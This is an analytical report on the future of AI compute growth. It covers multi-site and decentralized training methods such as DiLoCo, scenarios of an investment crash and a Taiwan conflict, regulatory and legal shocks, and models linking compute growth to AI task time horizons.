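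Consider a model with one trillion parameters. If each number in the gradient takes up 16 bits, a site has to send 16 trillion bits (2 terabytes) at every step and receive the same amount. Suppose the run has 250,000 steps, roughly as many as the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 needed according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). If the computing takes 100 days, each step takes about 35 seconds. Over a link of 10 gigabits per second, each exchange takes

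16 × 10¹² bits / 10¹⁰ bits per second = 1,600 seconds,

or 27 minutes. The table shows other speeds for a run at two sites, assuming the chips wait during each exchange.

| Link between the sites | Time for each exchange | Total length of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 60 megabits per second (typical home upload) | 3.1 days | about 2,100 years |
| 10 gigabits per second (business internet) | 27 minutes | 13 years |
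| 1 terabit per second | 16 seconds | 146 days |
| 10 terabits per second | 1.6 seconds | 105 days |
| 111 terabits per second | 0.14 seconds | 100.4 days |

Distance matters much less than bandwidth. A signal takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km through fibre, which is negligible in a 35-second step. Long fibres can also carry enough data. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) reports a simulation in which one wavelength of light carried 52 billion 16-bit values a second over 1,000 km. At that rate, sending the trillion-parameter gradient would take 19 seconds on one wavelength, or 0.3 seconds on the 64 wavelengths that a pair of fibres can carry.

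### Joining large campuses by fibre

Google trained Gemini Ultra, the largest of its first Gemini models, at multiple sites. Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, confirmed this to DCD but would not say how many. In 2024, SemiAnalysis expected four Google campuses around Omaha, Nebraska, to form a gigawatt-scale training cluster by 2026. Three are about 24 km from each other and the fourth is about 80 km away. Vahdat and Lohmeyer (2026), in *What’s next in Google AI infrastructure*, write that Google can now connect 134,000 of its newest TPUs in one data centre and more than a million across several sites, but they do not name a model that Google has trained on that scale.

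Microsoft has joined data centres over a much longer distance, about 1,100 km between Wisconsin and Atlanta, according to GeekWire. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes their shared dedicated network, which has 120,000 miles of fibre, some of it new and some bought years earlier. The company built the network because large training jobs were outgrowing the power and space available at one site. Its announcements do not give the bandwidth between them.

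OpenAI also trained GPT-4.5 at many locations, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on AI governance.

NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion parameters on about 3,000 chips split between two data centres roughly 1,000 km apart. Training ran at over 96% of its single-site speed. But the largest training systems have over 100 times as many chips. With more chips, each training step finishes sooner, leaving less time for the sites to exchange data.

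The cloud company WhiteFiber now sells two data centres 83 km apart as a single cluster, according to *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026). DriveNets, which supplied the network, measured 111.2 terabits per second between the sites, the fastest speed in the table above. At that speed, the trillion-parameter run would lose less than half a day.

### A 10-gigawatt run at 23 sites

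In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* worked through a much larger example, identifying 23 gas power plants in the eastern half of the United States, each with 300–800 megawatts of spare capacity. Building a data centre near each plant would give a total of 10 gigawatts, enough for about 3.7 million Nvidia Blackwell chips. A 4,800 km ring of fibre would connect the data centres.

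Epoch AI considered pretraining a model with 72 trillion parameters on all these chips for 100 days. This is harder than the earlier example because the model is 72 times as large and each step takes only about 5 seconds. To keep the delay below 5%, the sites must finish each exchange within about 250 milliseconds. That requires 6,000 terabits per second between neighbouring sites, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. Epoch AI calculated that the exchange would take about 220 milliseconds, of which distance accounts for only 24.

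The network would be cheap compared with the data centres it connects. Epoch AI put it at $410 million, with $290 million for laying the fibre and $120 million for switches, while the buildings and servers would cost about $240 billion. That estimate leaves out the transceivers that turn electrical signals into light. The network would need about 345,000 of them if each handled 800 gigabits per second. Even at $10,000 each, they would add $3.5 billion, or 1.4% of the cost of the buildings and servers.

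Such networks also look affordable based on actual spending. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports Patel as saying that Microsoft signed more than $10 billion in deals with fibre companies to connect its data centres. That is about a fifth of the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre, and the network can serve many of them.

The other difficulties are mostly practical. More sites and links mean more things that can fail. Developers need permits in several states and skilled workers at each site. New training methods might also require more communication, which would put owners of scattered sites at a disadvantage. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to build the largest campuses they can and to divide runs only when they can't get enough power in one place. It thinks they will divide runs that need more than about 10 gigawatts among sites of up to a few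 gigawatts each.

### How DiLoCo reduces the traffic

Sites can also exchange data less often. Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced a method for this in 2023 called DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training. Each round works as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same model, θ₀, and its own share of the training data.
2. Each site trains its copy for a set number of steps, often hundreds, without contacting the others.
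3. Site *m* subtracts its new parameters, θₘ, from the old ones to find how far its copy has moved.
4. The sites average these changes. With *M* sites, the average is Δ = (1/*M*) × Σ(θ₀ − θₘ).
5. A second training rule, the outer update, uses Δ as if it were an ordinary gradient and applies it to θ₀. It also adds some momentum, which means that it continues partly in the direction of earlier rounds.
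6. Every site receives the resulting model and starts the next round.

Without step 5, the new model would just be the average of the sites' models. The momentum makes the result much better. Epoch AI reports that in the original tests, sites could train alone for up to 500 steps with only a small loss of quality, which reduced the data exchanged 500-fold.

In the trillion-parameter example, a round of 500 steps takes 4.8 hours. An exchange at 10 gigabits per second still takes 27 minutes, but the sites make only one per round, so the run takes 9% longer instead of taking 13 years.

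This saving makes training less efficient, because the sites' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. In a 2025 study of how DiLoCo scales, going from one site to eight had the same effect as reducing training compute 1.5-fold. Epoch AI extrapolates this trend to a sixfold loss at 10,000 sites. A company that can't otherwise find enough power could tolerate the 1.5-fold loss, though it would cancel about a year of compute growth at the rates most forecasters expect after the slowdown. A sixfold loss would make training on thousands of small machines very wasteful.

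### Newer versions of the method

Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, divides the model into fragments and exchanges them one at a time while training continues. It also sends each number as 4 bits instead of 16 or 32. Together, these changes cut the required bandwidth to about a hundredth of what ordinary training needs.

Its successor, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026), lets each site train at its own speed instead of waiting for the others. A central program collects fragments of the model from whichever sites are ready and gives more weight to sites that have processed more text. If a site fails, the others continue, and the failed site later copies a recent version of the model from one of them.

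The team divided training among eight groups of chips and tested models with up to 9 billion parameters. The models did about as well as conventionally trained ones. A 2-billion-parameter model trained with the new method scored slightly worse on text tests after a short run (54.4% against 55.1%) and slightly better after a run 50 times as long (64.9% against 64.5%). The groups exchanged each fragment every 24 steps instead of every few hundred, so the results suggest that longer training and more frequent exchanges can eliminate the 1.5-fold loss. Results after further training of a 5-billion-parameter model were mixed, with higher scores in mathematics but lower ones on a test of general knowledge.

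*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions using only 2–5 gigabits per second of bandwidth. The model trained more than 20 times as fast as in a conventional run over the same distances, but the paper calls this comparison "somewhat contrived" because a company planning a conventional run would reserve much more bandwidth. The test is better evidence that the method works over ordinary connections between data centres than that it is faster than conventional training on a well-built network.

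At the same settings, with 4-bit numbers, two sites training the trillion-parameter model would need a connection of about 5 gigabits per second, which is at the top of the range Google used. Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt run would need a few terabits per second instead of 6,000. No published test comes close to either size, so large models may turn out to lose more quality than small ones.

Developers can save only so much bandwidth by sending updates with fewer bits. In Google's tests, 4-bit updates raised the model's prediction error by only 0.09%, but 2-bit updates raised it by 32%. Reddy found that a small language model tolerated 1-bit updates early in training, but a much smaller network trained to completion needed about 5 bits, so the early result is a poor guide to a full run.

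### Training over the internet

A more radical plan is to combine thousands of small data centres or home computers through ordinary internet connections. Several start-ups have trained models this way, but the models are small by current standards. Epoch AI listed the largest projects at the end of 2025.

| Project | Model size | How it worked |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, by Prime Intellect | 10 billion parameters | DiLoCo with 100 local steps and 8-bit updates |
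| Protocol Model, by Pluralis | 8 billion | split the layers of one model among machines |
| Consilience, by Nous Research | 40 billion | pretraining over the company's own network |
| Covenant72B, by Covenant AI | 72 billion (still in training) | DiLoCo, sending only the most important updates |
| INTELLECT-2, by Prime Intellect | 32 billion | reinforcement learning with more than 800 machines |

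The INTELLECT-1 training run spent 7 of every 45 minutes exchanging data between sites, or about 16% of its time. The resulting model was about as capable as one trained conventionally with a similar amount of compute. Streaming the data while training continues would recover much of the lost time.

Training on home computers is harder. With DiLoCo, each site has to hold a full copy of the model, and a trillion parameters take up 2 terabytes at 16 bits each, far more than a home graphics card can store. Pluralis avoids this by giving each machine only some of the layers, but the machines then have to exchange data during every training step. The company compressed those exchanges up to 100-fold and trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on volunteers' machines. Home connections are also slow, and even with 4-bit updates, a typical one would need 18.5 hours to upload the changes to a trillion-parameter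 model.

The largest pretraining runs over the internet that Epoch AI counted had used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest conventional runs. The internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs, and would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch AI doubts they will catch up, because these projects would struggle to gather enough chips. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, a fifth of the 10²⁶ that Anthropic gave as an upper limit for most of its recent models. The computers that run Bitcoin are worth about $30 billion, which would buy enough AI chips for roughly a one-gigawatt site.

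Training over the internet could therefore produce useful models outside the large companies, but it probably won't affect the growth of frontier training much. Companies that can afford frontier runs can also afford dedicated fibre, which leaves their expensive chips idle for less time.

### Why reinforcement learning is easier to spread out

Reinforcement learning needs much less communication than pretraining. Much of its compute goes to generating attempts at tasks, which each machine can do without communicating with the others. The machine needs a recent copy of the model and some problems, and it sends back only its attempts. A long attempt is less than a megabyte, while the gradient for a trillion-parameter model is 2 terabytes.

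Developers often use copies of a model that are two to five updates old, so a distant site can keep using its old copy while a new one is being sent. Sending a trillion-parameter model at 8 bits per parameter takes 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. If the central site updated the model every ten minutes, a distant site would always be using a copy one to three updates old.

INTELLECT-2 shows that this works in practice. Its scattered machines used four times as much compute generating attempts as its central machines used learning from them. Prime Intellect nevertheless trained the model's larger successor, INTELLECT-3, at a single site, which suggests that one site is still more convenient when a company can get enough chips there.

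By Todd's account, reinforcement learning now takes up most training compute, so a large part of a frontier run no longer needs a single huge campus. This weakens the argument that local power shortages will limit training, even if DiLoCo works poorly for very large models.

### What this does for compute growth

Training across many sites lets a run use more power than any one site can supply. It also makes the US grid's spare capacity more useful, because few places have several gigawatts available.

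The newer methods can handle the occasional cuts that come with this kind of power. If Epoch AI's 23 sites each went offline for the 22 hours a year in the Duke estimate, all at different times, one site would be offline for 506 hours a year, or about 6% of the time. A conventional run that stopped whenever a site was offline would lose those hours. With Decoupled DiLoCo, the other 22 sites could continue, and the run would lose only about 0.25% of its computing.

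Google's researchers also tested adding spare chips during a run. Doubling the number of chips for part of the run shortened it by 25%, while conventional training took slightly longer because bringing in the new chips took time. The method also works with chips of different generations, so companies can keep using older ones for training.

Training across many sites doesn't create chips or electricity. When a company uses spare capacity for training, it can't use that capacity to serve customers, and dividing a run among 23 sites takes at least as many chips and turbines as running it at one. Small sites would be useful even if companies couldn't link them, because companies could still use each one to serve customers or run experiments. Multi-site training therefore increases the size of the largest run more than it speeds up growth in the world's compute stock.

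Training across many sites could still have a large effect for a few years. At the end of 2025, the largest single site had about 2% of the world's AI compute, while OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20%. If each had about half of that, a training run across all of its sites could use four to five times as much compute as one at the largest site. This equals three to four years of growth at 1.55-fold a year. The actual gain would be smaller because both companies need many of their chips for customers and experiments. It would also come only once, and after that their training runs could grow only as fast as their total supply of chips.

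## What could make the slowdown sudden after all?

Nesov's figure of 10% yearly growth in spending is an average that includes a crash in the early 2030s and a faster recovery afterwards. Nesov expected the crash to bankrupt many AI companies or make them irrelevant, with Google as a possible exception.

A smooth forecast can hide a sudden crash in spending. Suppose forecasters are sure that spending will suddenly halve in the 2030s, but think it equally likely to happen in any year. The average across these scenarios changes gradually, even though spending drops abruptly in each one. Forecasts of a gradual slowdown are therefore only weak evidence that compute growth will slow gradually.

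### How earlier booms ended

Nesov used as a benchmark the telecom projects of companies such as Level 3 Communications and Global Crossing, which went bankrupt in 2002. These projects cost $10–14 billion around 2000, or $19–26 billion in 2025 dollars. OpenAI's Abilene site costs about as much, and the $140 billion system that *Slowdown After 2028* projected for 2028 would cost five to seven times as much.

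The whole industry's spending fell sharply too. Investment by US broadband companies rose from $55 billion in 1996 to $118 billion in 2000, then dropped to $57 billion in 2003, according to *U.S. Broadband Investment Rebounded in 2017* (Brogan, 2018). The table compares this with two other reversals.

| Reversal | Size of the fall | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| US broadband investment after 2000 | 52% in three years | still below the 2000 level in 2025 |
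| Investment by the memory maker Micron after 2022 | more than a third in one year | above the 2022 level by 2025 |
| US orders for nuclear reactors after 1973 | from about 40 a year to none after 1978 | next orders about 30 years later |

Long contracts helped delay the telecom crash. Lightwave's *Surviving the crunch in capital expenditures* reports that telecom companies' revenue peaked in 1998 but their spending kept rising until 2000, partly because they had signed two- to three-year construction contracts. AI companies have made similar commitments, so their spending could also keep rising for a year or two after revenue disappoints, which would leave more equipment unused when it stops.

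The telecom industry never had the fast recovery that Nesov expects for AI. It invested $92.6 billion in 2025, according to USTelecom's *Broadband Infrastructure*, so its spending had grown only about 2% a year since 2003, slightly less than inflation. One reason is that companies had already laid more fibre than they needed, and fibre lasts for decades. AI chips age within about five years, so a surplus would disappear much sooner. Buildings and power connections last longer, so when companies started buying chips again, they could save up to 40% of the cost of a data centre by reusing everything except the servers.

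Network use kept growing even though investment stayed low. Brogan cites a forecast that US internet traffic would grow almost 2.5-fold from 2016 to 2021, or about 20% a year, while investment was roughly flat. AI compute could also keep growing on a flat budget as long as chips keep getting cheaper.

Micron's recovery is a more hopeful precedent. Within two years of its cuts, demand from AI had created a memory shortage. AI chips age about as quickly as other computer hardware, so AI investment could recover just as fast if customers still wanted more computing.

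The nuclear industry shows how investment can stay low for decades. Rising construction costs and slower growth in electricity demand made new reactors unattractive, and US utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. US nuclear output still grew about sevenfold between 1973 and 1990, because builders finished plants ordered earlier. AI compute would keep growing for less time after investment fell, since a data centre takes only one to three years to build and its chips soon need replacing. By the time US utilities ordered reactors again, the country had few experienced builders left. ASML and its optics supplier Zeiss could similarly lose specialists who are hard to replace if orders stopped for several years.

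### Halving investment for three years

A simple example shows how much a crash would matter by 2040. In the smooth case, spending on AI compute grows 10% a year from 2030, and each dollar buys 25% more computing each year. Chips last five years, and output grew 2.2-fold a year before 2030, as in the earlier example of a growing stock.

In the crash cases, spending drops to half its 2030 level in 2031, stays there through 2033, and then grows at one of three rates. The last column shows how many years earlier the smooth case reaches the same compute stock.

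| Path of spending | Spending in 2040 (2030 = 100) | Compute stock in 2040 (2030 = 1) | Years behind the smooth case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth, 10% growth | 259 | 39 | – |
| Crash, then 20% growth | 179 | 24 | 1.5 |
| Crash, then 10% growth | 97 | 15 | 3.1 |
| Crash, then no growth | 50 | 9 | 4.7 |

The slowdown is sudden in the crash cases. Growth in the stock falls from 2.2-fold in 2030 to 1.32-fold in 2031, compared with 1.74-fold in the smooth case, but the stock never stops growing. If spending grows 10% a year after the crash, the stock grows slowest in 2035, two years after the crash ends. It grows only 18% that year because the large batch of chips bought in 2030 retires.

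Spending would have to grow 27% a year from 2034 to return to the smooth path by 2040. That is much slower than the hyperscalers' recent 70%, but far faster than telecom investment grew after its crash. If AI investment recovered that quickly, it would average 10% annual growth over the decade despite the crash, as in Nesov's forecast. The compute stock in 2040 would still be about 16% smaller than in the smooth case, because companies would have bought fewer chips in the meantime.

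### A conflict over Taiwan

A financial crash would reduce orders for chips, but a war could stop their production. Factories in Taiwan make about 90% of the advanced logic chips that AI needs, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put Taiwan's share of high-end chips at 97% in a speech reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *Taiwan chip dominance biggest threat to world economy says Bessent*.

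TSMC's main alternative site is in Arizona. Its first factory there reached high-volume production in late 2024 (Michigan Public, 2025). The second is due to start in the third quarter of 2027, according to an account of TSMC's October earnings call (张, 2026, *台积电法说会*). Equipment should start arriving at a third in September 2027 (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*).

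In July, TSMC raised its planned investment in Arizona by $100 billion to $265 billion. On 4 December its chief executive, C.C. Wei, announced another $100 billion for the United States, according to *TSMC Breaks Ground on Arizona Expansion, Pledges Another $100 Billion* (Levytam, 2026).

These investments will reduce the world's dependence on Taiwan only slowly. 张 reports that TSMC plans 13 more factories in Taiwan over the next several years and only five or six abroad. The US government wants domestic factories to meet 40% of the country's demand for advanced chips by the end of Donald Trump's term, but Taiwan has called a shift on that scale impossible.

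Todd's article for 80,000 Hours cites a 25% chance that China invades Taiwan before 2030, taken from the forecasting site Metaculus in February 2025. An invasion would probably destroy most of TSMC's factories. Todd thinks that an enormous effort to build new ones in the United States could restore some supply within a couple of years, and that a war might also lead governments to invest heavily in AI.

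Replacing most of the lost production would take longer. TSMC's first Arizona factory took more than four years from announcement to high-volume production. The company can build much faster in Taiwan. In October 2026 it announced an extra 3-nanometre factory in Tainan that should start production in the first half of 2028. But that speed depends on the suppliers and skilled workers concentrated in Taiwan, whom a war could kill, scatter or cut off.

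The supply of EUV machines would also limit rebuilding. If half of the 535 machines expected at the end of 2028 were in Taiwan and a war destroyed them, ASML would need almost two and a half years to replace them at its planned rate, leaving none for growth. Builders would have to finish new factories and train staff at the same time. Three to five years therefore seems a more realistic recovery time than two.

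Suppose chip output has been growing 1.55-fold a year when a war cuts it by 90% for three years. If chips last five years, the world's compute stock would shrink by about 22% over those three years instead of growing 3.7-fold. That would set compute back by about three and a half years of growth, and rebuilding would add to the delay. Owners could avoid most of the shrinkage by running old chips for longer, so AI developers would still have roughly the compute they started with.

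A blockade that left the factories intact would do less lasting damage. Production could restart soon after ships and planes returned, although equipment that had gone without spare parts would need repairs.

### Limits on capability, lawsuits and local bans

AI companies could also slow down by choice. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan offered to collaborate but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy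 to game.

A limit on capability wouldn't directly limit compute, because companies could keep buying chips to serve more customers with the models they were allowed to build. But investors would have less reason to pay for larger training runs, and revenue might grow more slowly if models stopped improving. If companies raised the limits in steps, progress could stop for a while and then jump, since the compute for a larger run might already be in place.

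A court could force a more abrupt stop. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profit organisations sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, seeking to block further development of the most advanced AI models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote company leaders' warnings about the dangers of AI. If the court granted a broad order, frontier training at these companies could stop almost at once, though they would certainly appeal. The order would not bind Chinese developers. It would leave the chips in place, so training could resume quickly if a higher court lifted the order.

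Local governments mostly restrict where companies can build. St. Charles, Missouri, banned new data centres for a year in August 2025, and Singapore stopped approving them from 2019 to 2022. Because developers can build elsewhere, such bans would cause a sudden slowdown only if many places with available power adopted them at around the same time, or if a national government imposed one.

Todd thinks a major regulatory crackdown driven by popular opposition could delay AI progress a lot but probably wouldn't stop it forever, because AI's military and economic advantages are so large. A country that stopped alone would worry about rivals, so a lasting limit probably needs an agreement that includes China. Such an agreement could directly limit chip production or use, which might keep compute growth low for as long as governments enforced it.

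### Which shocks have lasting effects

A shock delays compute growth if the growth rate later returns to what it would have been. In the example where spending grows 10% a year both with and without a crash, compute stays about three years behind the no-crash path. A recession followed by a normal recovery would cause this kind of delay, as would a blockade of Taiwan or a court order that a higher court soon overturned.

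A shock does more damage if it permanently slows the improvement of chips or the expansion of factories. Suppose a crash led chipmakers to cut research, so that price-performance improved only 1.15-fold a year instead of 1.25-fold. A dollar would buy less than half as much computing in 2040 as it otherwise would, and the gap would keep widening. Investors who had lost heavily might also refuse for years to fund the next large expansion, as happened with telecom networks and nuclear plants.

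The destruction of Taiwan's factories could have both temporary and lasting effects. Production would return within several years, but the concentration of suppliers and expertise might never fully recover. The Stimson Center cites those suppliers and that expertise as reasons most advanced chips will stay in Taiwan for the foreseeable future. The added cost of making chips elsewhere seems manageable. TSMC forecast in its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that its growing overseas factories would lower its gross margin, now about 68%, by 2–4 percentage points over the next several years. Slower development of new manufacturing processes would be a bigger loss, since a new process already takes five to seven years to reach high-volume production.

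## How much does slower compute growth slow AI progress?

Most forecasters expect compute to grow only about 1.4- to 1.55-fold a year in the 2030s, even without a war or a crash. Training compute has grown roughly fourfold a year in recent years. AI could still improve quickly if algorithms kept improving at the present rate. But researchers also need compute to improve algorithms, so slower compute growth might slow algorithmic progress too.

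### A model of compute and task length

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks progress by models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. If a model succeeds at half of the software tasks that take a skilled person an hour, its 50% time horizon is one hour. From 2019 to 2025, the 50% time horizon doubled about every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year.

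Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive the effect of compute on time horizons as follows:

1. The time horizon *Y* depends on effective compute, which is training compute *C* multiplied by algorithmic efficiency *A*. This gives *Y* = *F*(*AC*), where *F* is an unknown function.
2. Researchers improve efficiency by running experiments, which use compute *E*. The growth rate of *A* is proportional to *E*^λ / *A*^β. More experiments speed up progress, but each gain makes the next one harder to find.
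3. Efficiency can grow at a steady rate only if *E*^λ grows as fast as *A*^β. The growth rate of *A* therefore settles at λ/β times the growth rate of *E*.
4. Time horizons and compute have both grown at steady exponential rates. In this model, that means *F* is a power law, so *Y* is proportional to (*AC*)^γ.
5. If compute for training and for experiments grows at the same rate, then

growth of *Y* = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute.

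Since γ, λ and β are constants, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. These rates are measured on a log scale, so halving fourfold yearly growth gives twofold yearly growth.

The paper estimates γ at about 0.45 and takes λ/β, about 0.95, from earlier work on OpenAI. The table shows what these values imply for several rates of compute growth.

| Compute growth a year | Time horizon growth a year | Doubling time of the horizon |
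|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3.4-fold | 7 months |
| 2-fold | 1.8-fold | 14 months |
| 1.55-fold | 1.5-fold | 21 months |
| 1.4-fold | 1.3-fold | 28 months |

The first row matches the growth METR observed up to 2025.

### Testing the model on Llama and Qwen

To check the power law, Whitfill and colleagues compared models within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family were trained with the same methods but different amounts of compute. Time horizons for the Llama models came from METR's tasks, and the researchers estimated other time horizons from scores on different benchmarks.

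The researchers fitted one slope to all 30 data points on a logarithmic scale, allowing each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level. The slope explained 90.6% of the variation that remained after accounting for those starting levels. The largest models fell somewhat below the line, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which left the largest with too little text for its size. Adjusting for this raised the figure to 94.9%.

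The test covers about four orders of magnitude of training compute and is good evidence that time horizons rise with compute roughly as the model predicts. It provides no evidence about the more disputed half of the model, its explanation of where algorithmic progress comes from, because each family's methods stayed the same.

### Delays of four to seven years

Whitfill and colleagues then applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030. They assumed that compute would keep growing at the 2029–2030 rate after 2030 and that computing per dollar would keep rising at its 2018–2025 pace. In this scenario, compute growth slows from about 2028, and AI that can do one-month tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the milestone comes seven years later than the simple trend suggests.

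Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after compute growth has slowed. The delays are also longer if extra compute gradually becomes less effective, as the slight bend in the Llama and Qwen data weakly suggests. In a version of the forecast that allows for this, slower compute growth delays a 50% time horizon of one week by seven years instead of two.

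Progress since then has been faster than the model's starting trend. For AI models released in 2024 and 2025, the time horizon doubled about every 3.5 months, or grew roughly tenfold a year, according to the LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons*. Compute growth did not speed up nearly as much, so the steady relationship the model assumes no longer seems to hold.

Developers may have gained a one-time boost when they began using far more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that its index of model capabilities started rising 90% faster in April 2024, around when reasoning models appeared. If the boost was one-time, it brought the milestones forward but doesn't change how slowly the horizon will grow later. If the same compute growth will instead keep producing about twice as much horizon growth as before, 1.55-fold compute growth would still double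 the horizon every 11 months.

Time horizons also overstate what AI can do in ordinary research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Closing a 33-fold gap requires about five doublings, which would take a year and a half at the recent pace but nearly nine years if the horizon doubled every 21 months. A compute slowdown could therefore delay practical milestones more than benchmark scores.

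### How fast do algorithms improve?

Estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. Todd assumes efficiency improves threefold a year, while Epoch AI estimates sixfold. Whitfill and colleagues derive 3.5-fold from their model, but their 95% confidence interval runs from about twofold to 37-fold.

Prices have fallen even faster. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost around 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. But this cost also falls when chips get cheaper or sellers accept lower margins, so it doesn't measure algorithmic progress alone.

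The LessWrong post *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests an even higher rate for "catch-up" progress, the fall in the compute needed to match an existing model. Matching a known result is usually easier than producing a new one, partly because developers can train small models on the output of larger ones. A commenter adds that reasoning models complicate the measurement because they can reach the same score with less training by using more compute on each question. A rapid fall in the compute needed to match older models therefore doesn't show that the frontier would keep advancing at the same speed without more compute.

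### More experiments or better researchers?

People who think algorithmic progress mostly follows from compute point out that researchers have to test their ideas. A method that helps a small model may fail on a large one, so convincing tests need more compute as models grow. Whitfill and colleagues assume OpenAI uses only a tenth of its research compute for training, based on Epoch AI's finding that most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments.

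In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) of the AI Futures Project propose capping the share of compute that companies use to make AI more capable, which would force companies to do fewer experiments. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. In their example, a company starts at 64%, so the cap would cut its research compute roughly fourfold. The time-horizon model would also predict a delay of about a year, since a company whose compute grows fourfold a year would make up the loss in that time.

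The opposing view is that progress comes mainly from researchers' ideas and skill. Some of the best evidence for it comes from Kaplan, who writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic's upper limit for most of its 2026 models is 10²⁶ operations, including reinforcement learning. *Slowdown After 2028* puts GPT-4's pretraining in 2022 at about 2 × 10²⁵. A model at that limit would therefore have used only about five times as much compute as GPT-4 did four years earlier, or 1.5-fold growth a year.

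That is close to the rate forecasters expect for the 2030s, yet AI improved enormously over those four years, so slow growth in the compute used for final training runs evidently doesn't prevent fast progress. But the compute available for experiments grew much faster in that time, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The figures therefore fit both views. A general slowdown would leave companies with fewer chips for both experiments and training, and the 2022–2026 record doesn't cover that situation.

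In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues let algorithmic progress depend on researchers as well as experiments. Based on estimates for OpenAI, they give researchers a weight of 0.67 and compute 0.33, with staff growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then cuts growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. Including researchers makes little difference because their number grows much more slowly than compute, though AI labour could grow much faster than the number of human researchers.

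### What happened in 2026

OpenAI's recent pretraining data show how quickly progress can speed up. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the losses of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of unseen text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fits a trend to 13 of these models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

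More compute alone is unlikely to explain this, because under the scaling law compute would have had to grow about seven times as fast on a logarithmic scale. Either OpenAI's methods improved very quickly or it began using compute it had not previously put into pretraining.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that both happened, without any need for AI to have sped up the research. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president described the new base model of March 2026 as the result of two years of research, so a backlog of ordinary human work may have appeared all at once. Spreading the gains over the time since early 2024 would lower the rate to about 0.06 a year, less than three times the earlier pace.

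The measurements are also uncertain. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that OpenAI used only a small amount of held-out text and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact. Capability indexes don't show the same break. METR researchers suggest this may be because models differ in how well they use additional output (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

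Loss also doesn't measure improvements made after pretraining. Lorica (2026) explains in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. Algorithmic progress can therefore continue while loss hardly changes, as it did at OpenAI from 2023 to 2025.

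METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were growing 1.9 times as fast as the historical trend, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026). Outsiders can't check this estimate closely because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. dprkay thinks the public data also fit a single jump with Mythos, a larger kind of Claude model, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026).

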